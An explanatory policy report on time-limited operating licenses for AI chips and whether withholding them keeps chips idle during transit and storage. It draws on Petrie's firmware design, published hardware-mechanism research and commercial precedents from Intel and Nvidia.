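# Time-limited operating licenses for AI chips, and whether withholding them prevents use in transit or storage

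## What an operating license for a chip is

An operating license is a small, digitally signed file that an AI chip needs to work normally. When the license expires, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another. Researchers have proposed such licenses as a way for governments to control who uses the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. They differ from export licenses, which are a government's permission to ship goods abroad and have no effect on how the chip works.

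One possible use of operating licenses is to prevent chips from being run in transit or storage. Suppose several states agree to gather their AI chips into a small number of sites where inspectors can monitor them. The chips must be moved to those sites, and some will be moved again for repair or resale. They may spend days in trucks and months in warehouses, and the states want assurance that nobody runs them during that time. Inspectors can detect missing chips by counting them when they leave one site and again when they reach the next, but they can't tell from a count whether somebody unpacked two thousand chips, ran them for six weeks in a rented hall and packed them up again.

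Operating licenses seem to offer a way around this, because the issuer could withhold a new license until the chip arrives. Whether the chip would stay idle until then depends on any license it already held when it left and on how hard the license check is to defeat.

### Where the idea comes from

Two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the RAND Corporation, put the idea forward in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed tying a chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, much as a software company renews a product license. At RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote a paper on hardware mechanisms for enforcing export controls. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credited both groups with the idea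 and worked out a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips by a software update.

By then, the US government had asked for technical proposals of this sort. CNAS traces the request to a numbered section of the Commerce Department's export rule of October 25, 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register), which widened the chip controls of October 2022. Petrie cites the October 2022 rule instead. The request probably dates from October 2023, because CNAS's citation is more exact.

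No AI chip on sale appears to carry an operating license for governance purposes, so claims about how well one would work are mostly about designs on paper. Ansari observed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that engineers had hardly examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

### How the check works

The issuer grants licenses and may be a chipmaker, a regulator or a group of states acting together. It holds a private key, a secret number it uses to produce digital signatures. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and uses that key to check whether a signature was made with the private key. Nobody can produce a signature with the public key, so it is safe for the owner to read it.

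The basic sequence then runs as follows:

1. The issuer writes a license for one particular chip, states how much use it permits, and signs it.
2. The owner loads the file into the chip.
3. The chip tests the signature with its stored public key. If the test fails, the chip ignores the file.
4. If the test succeeds, the chip adds the permitted amount, the usage allowance, to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works.
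6. At zero the chip halts, or drops to a lower speed, until it has another valid license.

A signature alone only keeps out forged licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an owner might misuse a genuine one. The owner might load the same license repeatedly, so each license carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number it has already accepted. The owner might also copy one license onto a thousand chips. To prevent this, the license includes a device ID, which is unique to each chip and which the owner cannot change.

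The serial number is only useful if the chip keeps a record of it when the power goes off. Designers do this with a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise but not fall. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could burn one fuse for each license it uses. A burnt fuse stays burnt, so the count is very hard to lower. Because the chip eventually runs out of fuses, the method suits a number that goes up every few weeks but not a count of arithmetic operations.

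### What the meter counts and what happens at zero

Kulp's group at RAND divided any licensing scheme into three parts: a license, a meter and a throttling action. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, set out the scheme and the quantities that RAND thought a meter could track. They include calendar time, time switched on, energy, bytes moved to memory and multiply-accumulate operations (the multiply-and-add steps that make up most AI arithmetic). RAND also matched particular measurements with the kinds of work that they would pick up:

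| What the meter counts | What work it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and batches of data |
| Data moved over links between chips, such as Nvidia's NVLink | Training or running one model across many chips |
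| Data moved over PCIe, a general-purpose link inside the computer | Saving copies of a model in training, distributed training, loading data |
| Energy in joules | How heavily the hardware is in use |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use |

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Petrie prefers to count cycles because every AI chip can already do so and the count closely tracks running time. A cycle count doesn't show whether a chip is training a large model or doing other work, such as running a weather simulation. That hardly matters for chips in transit, since the parties want them to do no work at all. O'Gara and colleagues see some value in tracking several quantities together, because an attacker who tampers with one meter would have to keep the others consistent with it.

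Modern chips already have performance counters for many of these quantities, which programmers use to find out why their software is slow. But users can reset those counters, and a licensing meter must not allow that. The meter also has to handle a sudden loss of power, which matters for shipping because chips are normally unplugged before they are crated. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the reading to permanent memory at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and adding a small capacitor with enough charge to save the last reading when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could unplug the chip just before each save and get nearly an hour of unrecorded work every time.

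The throttling action is whatever the chip does when the allowance runs out. It might shut down all computation, or it might restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. A regulator might choose the milder version for a customer who is late with paperwork, because a throttled chip may still be useful to its owner. For chips in a warehouse, the milder version defeats most of the purpose, which is to keep them idle, because ten chips running at a tenth of their speed do the work of one at full speed.

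### Why "offline" licensing

Petrie, and O'Gara and colleagues, call the scheme offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer. The license check takes place entirely inside the chip. Many data centers keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. For those machines, Petrie proposes that the owner collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator through a web portal or by email. The signed licenses can come back the same way, and a technician can carry them to the machines on a memory stick.

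A licensed chip stops if no new license arrives, so the issuer does not have to find the chip to shut it down. Engineers call this arrangement a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The alternative would be a chip that runs until somebody sends it a command to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) rejects that approach because no such command would reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

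Because a license is a file that works offline, a chip owner can stockpile licenses, which means keeping valid but unused ones for a time when the issuer stops renewing. If the issuer sent out six months of licenses in advance to avoid monthly renewals, the owner may still have five of them on a laptop when the chips leave for another site. Withholding new licenses would not stop the owner from using those five, unless unused licenses also expire.

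### Three kinds of limit

"Time-limited" is a loose description, because a license can run out in several ways. It may permit a certain amount of work or running time, end on a calendar date, or require proof of fresh permission each time the chip starts. Writers do not always distinguish between these. O'Gara and colleagues, for instance, say a license expires when the chip has done a set amount of work, although no date is involved.

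To see the difference, suppose a chip has a license for 30 days of running time and has used 10 of them when it leaves its site on March 1. It then sits in a warehouse for 92 days, until June 1.

**An amount of work.** The chip left with 20 days of running time. On a chip that ticks a billion times a second, this is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles. After 92 days in the box it still has 20 days, because the meter only moves when the chip runs. The permission that a chip still has when it leaves a site is its residual allowance, and for a license of this kind it is easy to write down:

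R = A − U + kL

Here A is the allowance already loaded, U is the part already used, k is the number of unused licenses the owner has kept for this chip, and L is the running time each one adds. The formula does not include calendar time. With no stockpiled licenses, anyone who takes the chip out of its box in April can run it for 20 days. With three stockpiled 30-day licenses, R is 110 days, which is longer than the chip's stay in the warehouse, so the chip could run the entire time even if the issuer withheld every new license from March to June.

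Everything in the table above behaves this way, because an unplugged chip moves no data and completes no clock cycles. Calendar time is the exception among the quantities RAND suggests, and a meter for it is a clock.

**An expiry date.** Suppose the license also expires on March 31. The chip can then run until the end of March at the latest, even if the meter shows some allowance left, and it should be unusable from April onwards. Stockpiled licenses with the same date expire too. A dated license therefore loses usable time while the chip is in storage, as the parties to an agreement would want. This works only if the chip has the right date, which requires a real-time clock, a circuit that keeps calendar time, usually on a battery while the device is off. O'Gara and colleagues propose such clocks as a remedy for stockpiling and warn that attackers may try to slow them down.

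O'Gara and colleagues also mention licenses that nobody can activate after a set date. Such a deadline would invalidate the three spare licenses in the example, but the 20 days already on the meter would remain usable. For a chip in a box, the date therefore has to end the use of activated licenses as well as prevent new activations.

The remaining method, **fresh permission**, does not use dates. When the chip starts up, it generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The owner sends the nonce to the issuer, who signs a reply that is valid only for that nonce. The chip rejects old replies because they were signed for earlier nonces. Nobody can stockpile replies, because the issuer cannot sign one for a nonce that does not exist yet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* bases its entire design on exchanges of this kind, and Petrie suggests something similar for chips that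 have no secure place to record used licenses.

In the example, the chip lost its power when workers crated it. If somebody plugs it in during April, it produces a new nonce, the issuer sends no reply, and the chip does not compute. This does not depend on a battery lasting until June. Every restart requires a message to the issuer and a reply, which is a nuisance in a data center where chips restart often. A check only at start-up would also fail to stop a chip that keeps its power during the move, because that chip never restarts. Petrie's version addresses this by granting a set number of operations with each reply, after which the chip needs another. This combines fresh permission with a work limit, so the owner of a running chip can gain at most the unused part of one grant.

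### What the check itself depends on

All of this assumes that the check runs as designed. In most proposals, part of the check is in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the check, and then the kind of license makes no difference. A bypass is any change to software or hardware that lets a chip compute without a valid license.

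The common defense against altered firmware is secure boot, a start-up check that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot is closely related to licensing, since the chip checks a signature in both cases. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot already includes an extreme form of throttling, because a chip with unapproved firmware does not start at all. However, firmware from before the licensing scheme also has a valid signature, so an owner could load it and run the chip without licenses. Chipmakers guard against this with rollback protection, a record of the oldest acceptable version that can only be updated to a newer one.

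The issuer also needs to check remotely that a chip has the right firmware and has used up its earlier licenses. Attestation is meant to allow this by having the chip sign a report on its own state with a key stored inside it. Petrie proposes that regulators require these reports before granting more licenses, which would reveal owners who are stockpiling unused ones. However, an attacker who extracts the signing key can forge the reports.

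### How hard someone might try

Whether a license check is secure depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes three adversarial settings, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. CNAS uses "adversary" as people in computer security do, to mean anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a rule as well as a hostile state.

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A cloud company with a valuable business to protect might fit this description.
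- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. A state that secretly cheats on an agreement while remaining a party to it would belong here.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. One example is a state that has decided to leave the agreement and keep the chips.

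The protection a chip needs in storage depends on who holds it. For a company that fears exposure, a work limit with a small residual allowance and a seal on the crate may be enough. A covert cheater has months of privacy with the hardware and a strong reason to leave no trace, so protection depends largely on whether tampering leaves marks that an inspector at the next site can find. CNAS thinks tamper-evident devices could suffice where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. If a state has openly stopped complying, evidence of tampering comes too late to prevent anything. The lock alone must then withstand attackers with laboratories, and CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand.

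Many defenses against tampering need electricity, but a chip in a box has no mains power. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside a protective enclosure to keep the tamper sensors running during shipping and storage. They also want a complete loss of power to trigger the same response as a detected break-in, such as erasing the chip's keys, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to die.

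## A license check added by firmware update: the 2024 design

The quickest way to put a license check on existing chips is to change their firmware. Petrie published a design for this in April 2024. He kept it as simple as he could so that a chipmaker could deploy it within a year, including on chips it had already sold.

### From license to halt

Petrie's license is a small file that names one chip and gives a license number and a number of clock cycles. The issuer's signature covers all three.

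When the chip starts, secure boot runs first. The licensing firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license, and accepts one only if:

- the chip named in the license is this chip
- the license number is higher than any the chip has used before
- the allowance is a sensible number (not a negative one, for example)
- the signature fits the contents of the file and the issuer's public key.

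If no license passes the check, the chip reports an error, requests a license and does no computation. If one passes, the firmware records the license number as used before adding the cycles to the meter. In the reverse order, an owner could cut the power after the chip added the cycles but before it recorded the number, then load the same license again.

The meter then counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. Petrie would like chips to hold several licenses at once, so that renewals don't interrupt approved customers' work.

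His example license permits 10¹⁵ cycles. How long that lasts depends on the chip's speed. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the sum is

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds

or about 163 hours, which is 6.8 days. If the owner slows the chip to 1 GHz, the same license lasts 11.6 days, but the chip does no more work in total.

### What a power cut erases

The meter reading disappears when the chip loses power. The chip has already recorded the license as used, so the owner cannot load it again and loses the unused allowance. Petrie counts this as a drawback for owners. To preserve the unused allowance, the chip would need permanent memory that its own firmware can rewrite but an outsider cannot, and he does not assume that existing chips have such memory.

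The drawback is useful for chips in storage. The chip in the earlier example left its site with 20 days of running time on its meter, and under Petrie's design it would lose all 20 when workers unplugged it. If the design saved the reading to permanent memory, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, the chip would keep its 20 days in the crate.

Unused licenses survive a power cut because they are only files. The residual allowance of an unplugged chip is therefore

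R = kL

where k is again the number of unused licenses for that chip and L is the running time each one adds. If k is zero, the chip cannot start work until the issuer sends something. If the owner has kept 14 licenses of 6.8 days each, the chip can run for 95 days, which is longer than its 92 days in the warehouse. That is a maximum, because every further power cut costs the owner the rest of a license. An owner with 2,000 chips would need 28,000 files, since each license works on one chip only, but files this small would fit on a memory stick.

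Stockpiling is therefore the main gap when renewals stop. Petrie's remedy, attestation of used licenses, requires the chip to hold a private key that its owner cannot read, the chipmaker to keep a list of the matching public keys, and the new firmware to put the highest used license number into the signed report. Petrie is not sure that current reports include even the chip's record of its minimum firmware version, and hopes a chipmaker could add it as another field. At a site with no internet connection, somebody also has to carry the reports out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses location checks that rely on the same kind of private key, and finds it unclear whether current chips could protect one from an attacker with physical access.

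If the reports are reliable, the issuer can calculate the maximum number of unused licenses an owner could have. Suppose it has issued licenses 1 to 40 for a chip, and the chip reports that the highest number it has used is 37. The owner has at most three licenses left, which would last about 20 days. If the issuer sends each new license only after receiving proof that the previous one is in use, the owner will never have more than one spare.

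The numbering rule would also let the issuer invalidate an owner's unused licenses before a chip is moved. The issuer could send license 41 with an allowance of a single cycle and ask the owner to load it. Once the chip reported that it had used license 41, it would reject licenses 38 to 40. This has to happen while the chip has power, preferably with an inspector present. Petrie rates attestation as only of medium importance, below secure boot and protected memory. That rating seems too low for chips about to leave a site, because without a report the issuer cannot tell whether the owner has any spare licenses.

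### License reuse and the shortage of fuses

The rule against using a license twice is only as reliable as the chip's record of used numbers. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, an owner may be able to restore an earlier copy, and the chip will then treat a used license as new. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the earlier copy also has a valid signature.

Petrie therefore wants the chip to burn a fuse for each license, in the same kind of memory that protects the firmware version. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. The table shows how long each license would have to last for different numbers of fuses to cover five years of continuous running.

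| Spare fuse bits | Licenses per year | Running time each license must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 183 days |
| 100 | 20 | 18 days |
| 268 | 54 | 6.8 days (10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz) |
| 1,826 | 365 | 1 day |

With 100 bits, each license must last about 18 days, so one spare license would let someone run a diverted chip for 18 days. With 10 bits, each license must last six months, so withholding renewals would do little to prevent the use of a chip that spends three months in a warehouse. Petrie acknowledges in a footnote that large allowances extend the time a chip can run without authorization.

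Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip discards the rest of its license at each power cut and uses up another license and another fuse each time it starts again. An owner who switched a chip off and on once a week would burn 100 fuses in less than two years, however long each license could have lasted. After that, the chip could not record another license.

A chipmaker could provide more fuses in a new chip, but it cannot add them to an old one by a firmware update. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, estimates that daily licenses for five years would take about 2,000 bits of antifuse memory, which is one-way like fuses, except that writing a bit makes a connection instead of breaking one. The paper also says that writing those bits requires an external high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable. The firmware would therefore have to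 confirm that the chip had written the bits before releasing any cycles.

As a fallback in the 2024 design, a chip without suitable memory requests new permission from the issuer each time it starts. Petrie considers this second best because it makes the system more complex. For storage it looks like the better choice, because it uses no fuses and a message at every restart is little trouble for a chip that is supposed to stay in storage.

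### Ways around the firmware

An attacker who replaced the firmware would remove other protections along with the license check, because those also run in firmware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, notes that someone who can modify the firmware can disable attestation. The issuer would then lose the reports it uses to detect stockpiling.

Secure boot is the defense against firmware with the license check removed. The *SL5 Standard* requires a chip to reject such firmware even when an attacker has full control of its host computer. This protection depends on secure boot having no flaws. O'Gara and colleagues list how well existing secure boot technology would protect a licensing scheme as an open question. They point out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users, whereas here the user may be the attacker and has physical access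 to the chip.

Older firmware is harder to exclude because its signature is genuine. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on vehicle security modules, describes the same problem in cars, where attackers install an older, vulnerable version that the manufacturer once signed. The paper's remedies are version counters in tamper-resistant memory, fuses that block a return to earlier versions, and a version number that the signature covers. Petrie relies on the same kind of rollback protection, which a chipmaker can set at the factory for new chips. On a chip already sold, the old firmware still runs without a license until the owner installs the new firmware and raises the minimum version.

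Petrie wants owners to prove by attestation that they have raised the minimum firmware version. If governments cannot compel the update, he suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases, though neither would persuade a smuggler. States that agreed to move their chips to monitored sites would have to check this attestation for every chip before it left, because a chip that had missed the update would have no license check.

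Rollback protection also does not prevent the use of flaws in versions that are still accepted. Any signed release at or above the minimum version will run, so one faulty release may be enough for a bypass. The chipmaker can publish a corrected version and raise the minimum, but this only helps chips that install the correction. Petrie warns that a chip last updated before the faulty release could use that release indefinitely. A chip remains in this position while it is in a warehouse, since nobody updates it there. The issuer could refuse licenses to chips without the correction, but an owner with a working bypass would not need one. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly before publishing it, which makes a flaw less likely but cannot rule one out.

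Finally, an attacker might steal the manufacturer's signing key, or an employee might add a back door to an official release. Any chip that trusts the key would then accept the altered firmware. The firmware also contains the issuer's public key, which the thief could replace in order to write licenses at will. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to guard against theft of the issuer's key, but that would not help here, because altered firmware need not check for them. The manufacturer has to keep its signing key safe, because if the key is stolen, it can be revoked only on chips that receive the revocation.

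An attacker who leaves the firmware in place might still tamper with signal wires so that cycles go uncounted, find work that avoids the points where the chip compares the meter with the allowance, or disable the halt itself. Petrie would have the chip discard its remaining allowance if several meters disagreed. He would also attach the usage checks to operations that the chip performs often and cannot easily avoid. He has no general defense for the halting mechanism, because any defense would depend on how the chipmaker builds it. Ansari doubts meters based on existing performance counters and judges them the weakest of three approaches against a hostile owner, partly because firmware interfaces give access to the counters.

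### The H100 and the development estimates

Petrie thought that the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote, might already have the necessary hardware. He relied on Nvidia's March 2024 product brief, according to which a component called the CEC checks the firmware before the processor can start, and provides rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection requires some protected permanent memory to hold the minimum version number. Petrie concluded that the H100 has every feature he rated as highly important.

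The brief is evidence that protected memory exists somewhere on the product, but licensing firmware may not be able to write to it, since the memory may belong to the CEC and not to the processor that does the computing. Petrie says he does not know how much of it is free. Attestation looks somewhat more feasible. Ansari, citing RAND's report, says that Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture and that the chip can already produce attestation reports. Those reports would still need a field for used licenses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious than Petrie about the whole approach, and says only that firmware-based licenses may be possible on current chips.

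Petrie guessed that a chipmaker could develop a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He thought the job was probably simpler than the limiter on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to recognise a particular kind of work, but he said the estimate was hard to make without non-public details of the chips. The figures cover only development. Outside testing and persuading owners to install the update would take more time, although Petrie hoped that the first deployment could happen within 12 months. He used CNAS's estimate of two to four years for a sturdier version in new hardware.

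The sturdier version is necessary because the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, as Petrie concedes. He argues that such attacks are hard to repeat. A firmware bypass is a file that an attacker can use on thousands of chips with almost no extra work, whereas an attacker who alters the hardware has to do so for each chip, perhaps with expensive equipment and some failures. To unlock 2,000 chips in the first month of storage, a laboratory would have to alter about 65 a day.

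That would probably deter a company. It is less likely to deter a state, which might be content with a few hundred working chips and could spend years practising on others of the same model before the shipment. Petrie accepts in his later paper that firmware-based mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. His 2024 design relies on unannounced inspections, and possibly tamper-evident packaging, to catch owners who have altered their chips.

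### Whether anyone has built it

Nobody appears to have published a working version of the design more than two years after Petrie proposed it. In April 2026, Ansari placed hardware-enforced licensing in the "requires R&D" category, which he defines as plausible technology without working prototypes. However, he thought licensing built on commercial chips' existing security features needed engineering effort but no fundamental research. Petrie similarly considers the basic mechanism fairly easy to build but hard to protect against a determined attacker. Ansari relied on published work, so he would have missed a private prototype at a chipmaker. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) also lists firmware-based licensing among the proposals and cites recent surveys that found enforcement mechanisms to be mostly policy ideas.

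Outsiders would need the chipmaker's cooperation to test the design on a real AI chip, because secure boot rejects their firmware. Petrie wanted independent auditors and researchers to attack the system before its release, and suggested rewards for anyone who found a flaw. He hoped chipmakers would take part if the lock allowed them to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

Nvidia has publicly rejected the idea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company said in August 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches and that adding them would be a gift to hackers. It has been more willing to consider software that reports on chips without stopping them. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an update that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with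 Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately, planned to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips, and was exploring support for the generation that includes the H100. This suggests that a chipmaker can add some governance functions to existing chips through a software update, although customers can choose not to install the location check.

The nearest hardware test seems to be on a different kind of device, an FPGA, whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built a gate that checks permission before an accelerator starts each job, and tested it with a small language model running on the FPGA. A separate authority seals each approved job with a secret key and a sequence number. The gate accepts only a number higher than the last, much as Petrie's chip does with licenses. It released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that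 El-Hadedy altered or repeated, and added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

The result is good evidence that hardware can enforce single-use permissions against hostile software with little loss of speed. But El-Hadedy did not design the gate to resist an owner with physical access, and it approves individual jobs rather than an amount of running time. A reset also erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so trusted software must set it up again and hostile software must have no way to trigger the reset. A chip in Petrie's design must keep its record of used licenses through months in a crate, and the owner decides when to switch it on.

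## Restrictions already sold in chips: Intel On Demand, Nvidia's license leases and its mining limiter

Chipmakers have already, for commercial reasons, sold hardware that does less than it could until the customer pays, or that slows down for certain kinds of work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such restrictions can help a company keep its markets separate. For example, Nvidia would rather sell data-center chips to customers who train AI models, but some have bought large numbers of its gaming processors and linked them together instead, in breach of its terms.

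Intel sold licenses that switched on parts of a server processor. Nvidia leases licenses for one of its software products, and in 2021 it began to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Each of these restrictions used some of the mechanisms that an operating license would need, though none had to withstand a government's attempts to bypass it.

### Intel On Demand

Intel launched On Demand in January 2023 with its 4th Gen Xeon Scalable server processors, which contained extra circuits that stayed off until the customer bought a license. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024), a guide for its server buyers, lists circuits for encrypting, compressing and moving data, querying databases and sharing work among the processor's cores, as well as an upgrade for encrypted memory. For the next generation, Intel added a function that combines several disks. Without a license, the rest of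 the processor still worked, but certain jobs ran more slowly.

Customers could buy a license with the server or add one later. For a later purchase, Lenovo's procedure was as follows:

1. The customer orders a feature, and Lenovo emails an authorization code.
2. The customer looks up the processor's inventory number, which identifies that one processor.
3. On Lenovo's website, the customer enters the code, the inventory number and the server's details, and downloads an activation key.
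4. The customer uploads the key to the server.
5. The customer switches the server off and on again, and the feature becomes available.

The server doesn't need an internet connection for this, because the customer can download the key on another computer. Petrie proposed much the same procedure for AI chips in disconnected data centers.

The checks are similar too. A key produces an error if it was made for another processor or has already been installed. Customers must install keys in the order they acquired them. Intel (2022) also published the layout of the processor's license record, which includes a license count that only increases.

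Intel keeps this record in permanent memory that the processor can rewrite, whereas Petrie's design would burn a fuse for each license. Intel's memory is also limited. The processor gives warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of the permitted number of updates, and Lenovo has an error message for a processor with no space left. The limit hardly matters to a customer who buys two or three upgrades over the life of a server, but weekly licenses would reach it much faster.

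### Whether an On Demand license could expire

On Demand licenses do not appear to expire. Intel describes two types, a one-time upgrade and a metered upgrade, and neither has a field for an end date or a maximum running time. Intel does not explain some bytes in the license file, so an undocumented limit is possible, but the processor's firmware ignores most of those bytes. Intel told ServeTheHome, in answers published in *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*, that customers would pay either once or periodically. Periodic payment does not require the license to expire, since a customer can be billed regularly for a license that stays valid.

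For metered licenses, the processor keeps a running count for each feature. It also has a 32-bit master counter of the time it has been powered up. By default, this counter rises by one each second, so it would take 136 years to fill. Intel doesn't describe any action triggered when a count reaches a certain value, so the meter seems to have been only for billing.

A counter like this would still be useful for chips in storage. An inspector could read the counter before the chip left one site and again after it reached the next. If someone had run the chip for six weeks in between, the second reading would be about 3.6 million seconds higher. The AI chip would need its own counter, though, because its owner could move it to a server with a different Xeon processor.

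The inspector would also need to know that the reading was genuine. Intel's processors can provide evidence of this through attestation, in which the processor signs hashes (short fingerprints of data) of its license and meter records on request. This is close to the report that Petrie wanted from AI chips. Intel's documentation suggests the feature is practical in a commercial processor, but does not show how well the signing key would withstand an attack by the owner.

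Replacements are a weaker point. If a processor fails, the customer can enter its inventory number and that of the new processor on Lenovo's website and receive a new key. Lenovo's ten steps do not include removing the license from the old processor, which may be too broken to respond anyway. A customer who falsely reported a failure might end up with two licensed processors, which would cost Intel or Lenovo the price of an upgrade. Under an agreement to gather AI chips at monitored sites, the issuer would have to collect the failed chip or see it destroyed before licensing the new one.

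### Whether Intel still offers it

By 2026, Intel seemed to have abandoned On Demand without announcing it. Maruccia's *Intel has abandoned its controversial "On Demand" processor technology* reported that Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, and had removed many related pages from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* inferred from these changes that the program was over. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. However, an Intel support page last reviewed on February 9, 2026 still listed On Demand for 5th Gen processors, so some owners of older models may still have been able to buy upgrades.

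Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they owned. ServeTheHome noted that Intel did not sell the locked processors at a discount, and it expected some buyers to turn to AMD. Intel had drawn the same reaction about 15 years earlier, when it sold an activation code that unlocked more cache memory and another feature on one Pentium model. TechRadar described that service as widely panned and quickly discontinued.

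These objections would matter less if a government required the lock or made it a condition of sale. A more relevant lesson is that time-limited licenses depend on the issuer's continued interest. Customers who bought a one-time upgrade from Intel should be able to keep it, because their licenses need no renewal. If each license had lasted only a month, Intel would have had to keep issuing them for as long as anybody used the processors.

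On Demand provides little evidence about how well a license check resists attack. Tom's Hardware doubted that the program was ever widely adopted, and few people would have had a reason to bypass a check on optional features.

### Nvidia's borrowed licenses

Nvidia's virtual GPU software does use licenses that expire. It lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one physical server, share a graphics processor. Companies use it, for instance, to give office workers a remote desktop or engineers a remote workstation.

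Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server over the network when it starts. According to Nvidia, it returns the license when it shuts down so that another machine can use it. A machine that crashes or loses power cannot return its license. Nvidia (2025) describes customers who ran out of licenses this way because the server held each one for seven days before releasing it. Their administrators could fix this by choosing a shorter borrowing period.

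The borrowing period also limits how long a machine can work without contacting the server. With a seven-day period, a machine that lost its connection just after obtaining a license should have about a week before the license ran out. A shorter period frees unused licenses sooner but leaves less time to repair a network fault. An issuer of AI chip licenses would face the same tradeoff. Short licenses reduce how long a diverted chip can keep running, but they make it more likely that a delayed renewal will stop an honest customer's work. Nvidia's control panel has shown users the license's expiry date since the Release 495 driver.

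A machine without a license does not stop at once. As Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* explains, it starts at full capability and gets slower the longer it remains unlicensed. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the eventual restrictions:

- The display updates at most three times a second.
- The machine gets only limited use of the graphics processor's resources, which prevents some applications from running correctly.
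- CUDA, the Nvidia software platform on which most AI programs run, is disabled.

Losing CUDA would stop most AI work, so the final penalty is close to what an operating license needs. The delay before it takes effect is reasonable for a paying customer with a faulty network connection. On an AI chip in a warehouse, the delay would let anyone who unpacked the chip run it for a while without a license, and possibly again after each restart. A lock for stored chips has to block computation until the chip has a valid license, as Petrie's design does.

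Returning licenses at shutdown would not by itself prevent an AI chip from being used in transit, because the owner could keep a copy of the license file. The issuer would still have to make the chip reject the old licenses before shipping.

Nvidia checks licenses mainly in software, and describes this as software enforcement. The license server identifies a machine by its MAC address, a network hardware identifier that an administrator can change on a virtual machine. Nvidia enforces some licensing terms only through the contract. This is reasonable protection against unpaid use by companies that want support and don't want a lawsuit. A state that had taken possession of the servers would have neither concern, so the system's commercial success is little evidence of what a hostile owner could do.

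### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter had much more determined opponents. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum, the main currency mined on graphics cards, at about half the normal speed. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum mining and let games and other work run at full speed.

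Nvidia said that miners could not simply remove the limit, because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another. Within three weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia released a driver that lifted the limit. It said that a test version for developers had accidentally included code meant for internal use. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The company later shipped revised cards that needed a newer driver, but owners of the original cards could keep using the withdrawn one.

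In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to several faster cards, and miners tried to defeat it on those too. The speeds below are approximate and come from press reports and software developers' claims at the time.

| Date | Event | Mining speed compared with an unrestricted card |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without it | Up to 100%, on some computers |
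| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly defeats the limiter on newer cards | 70% |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases software that defeats it on most cards | 100% |

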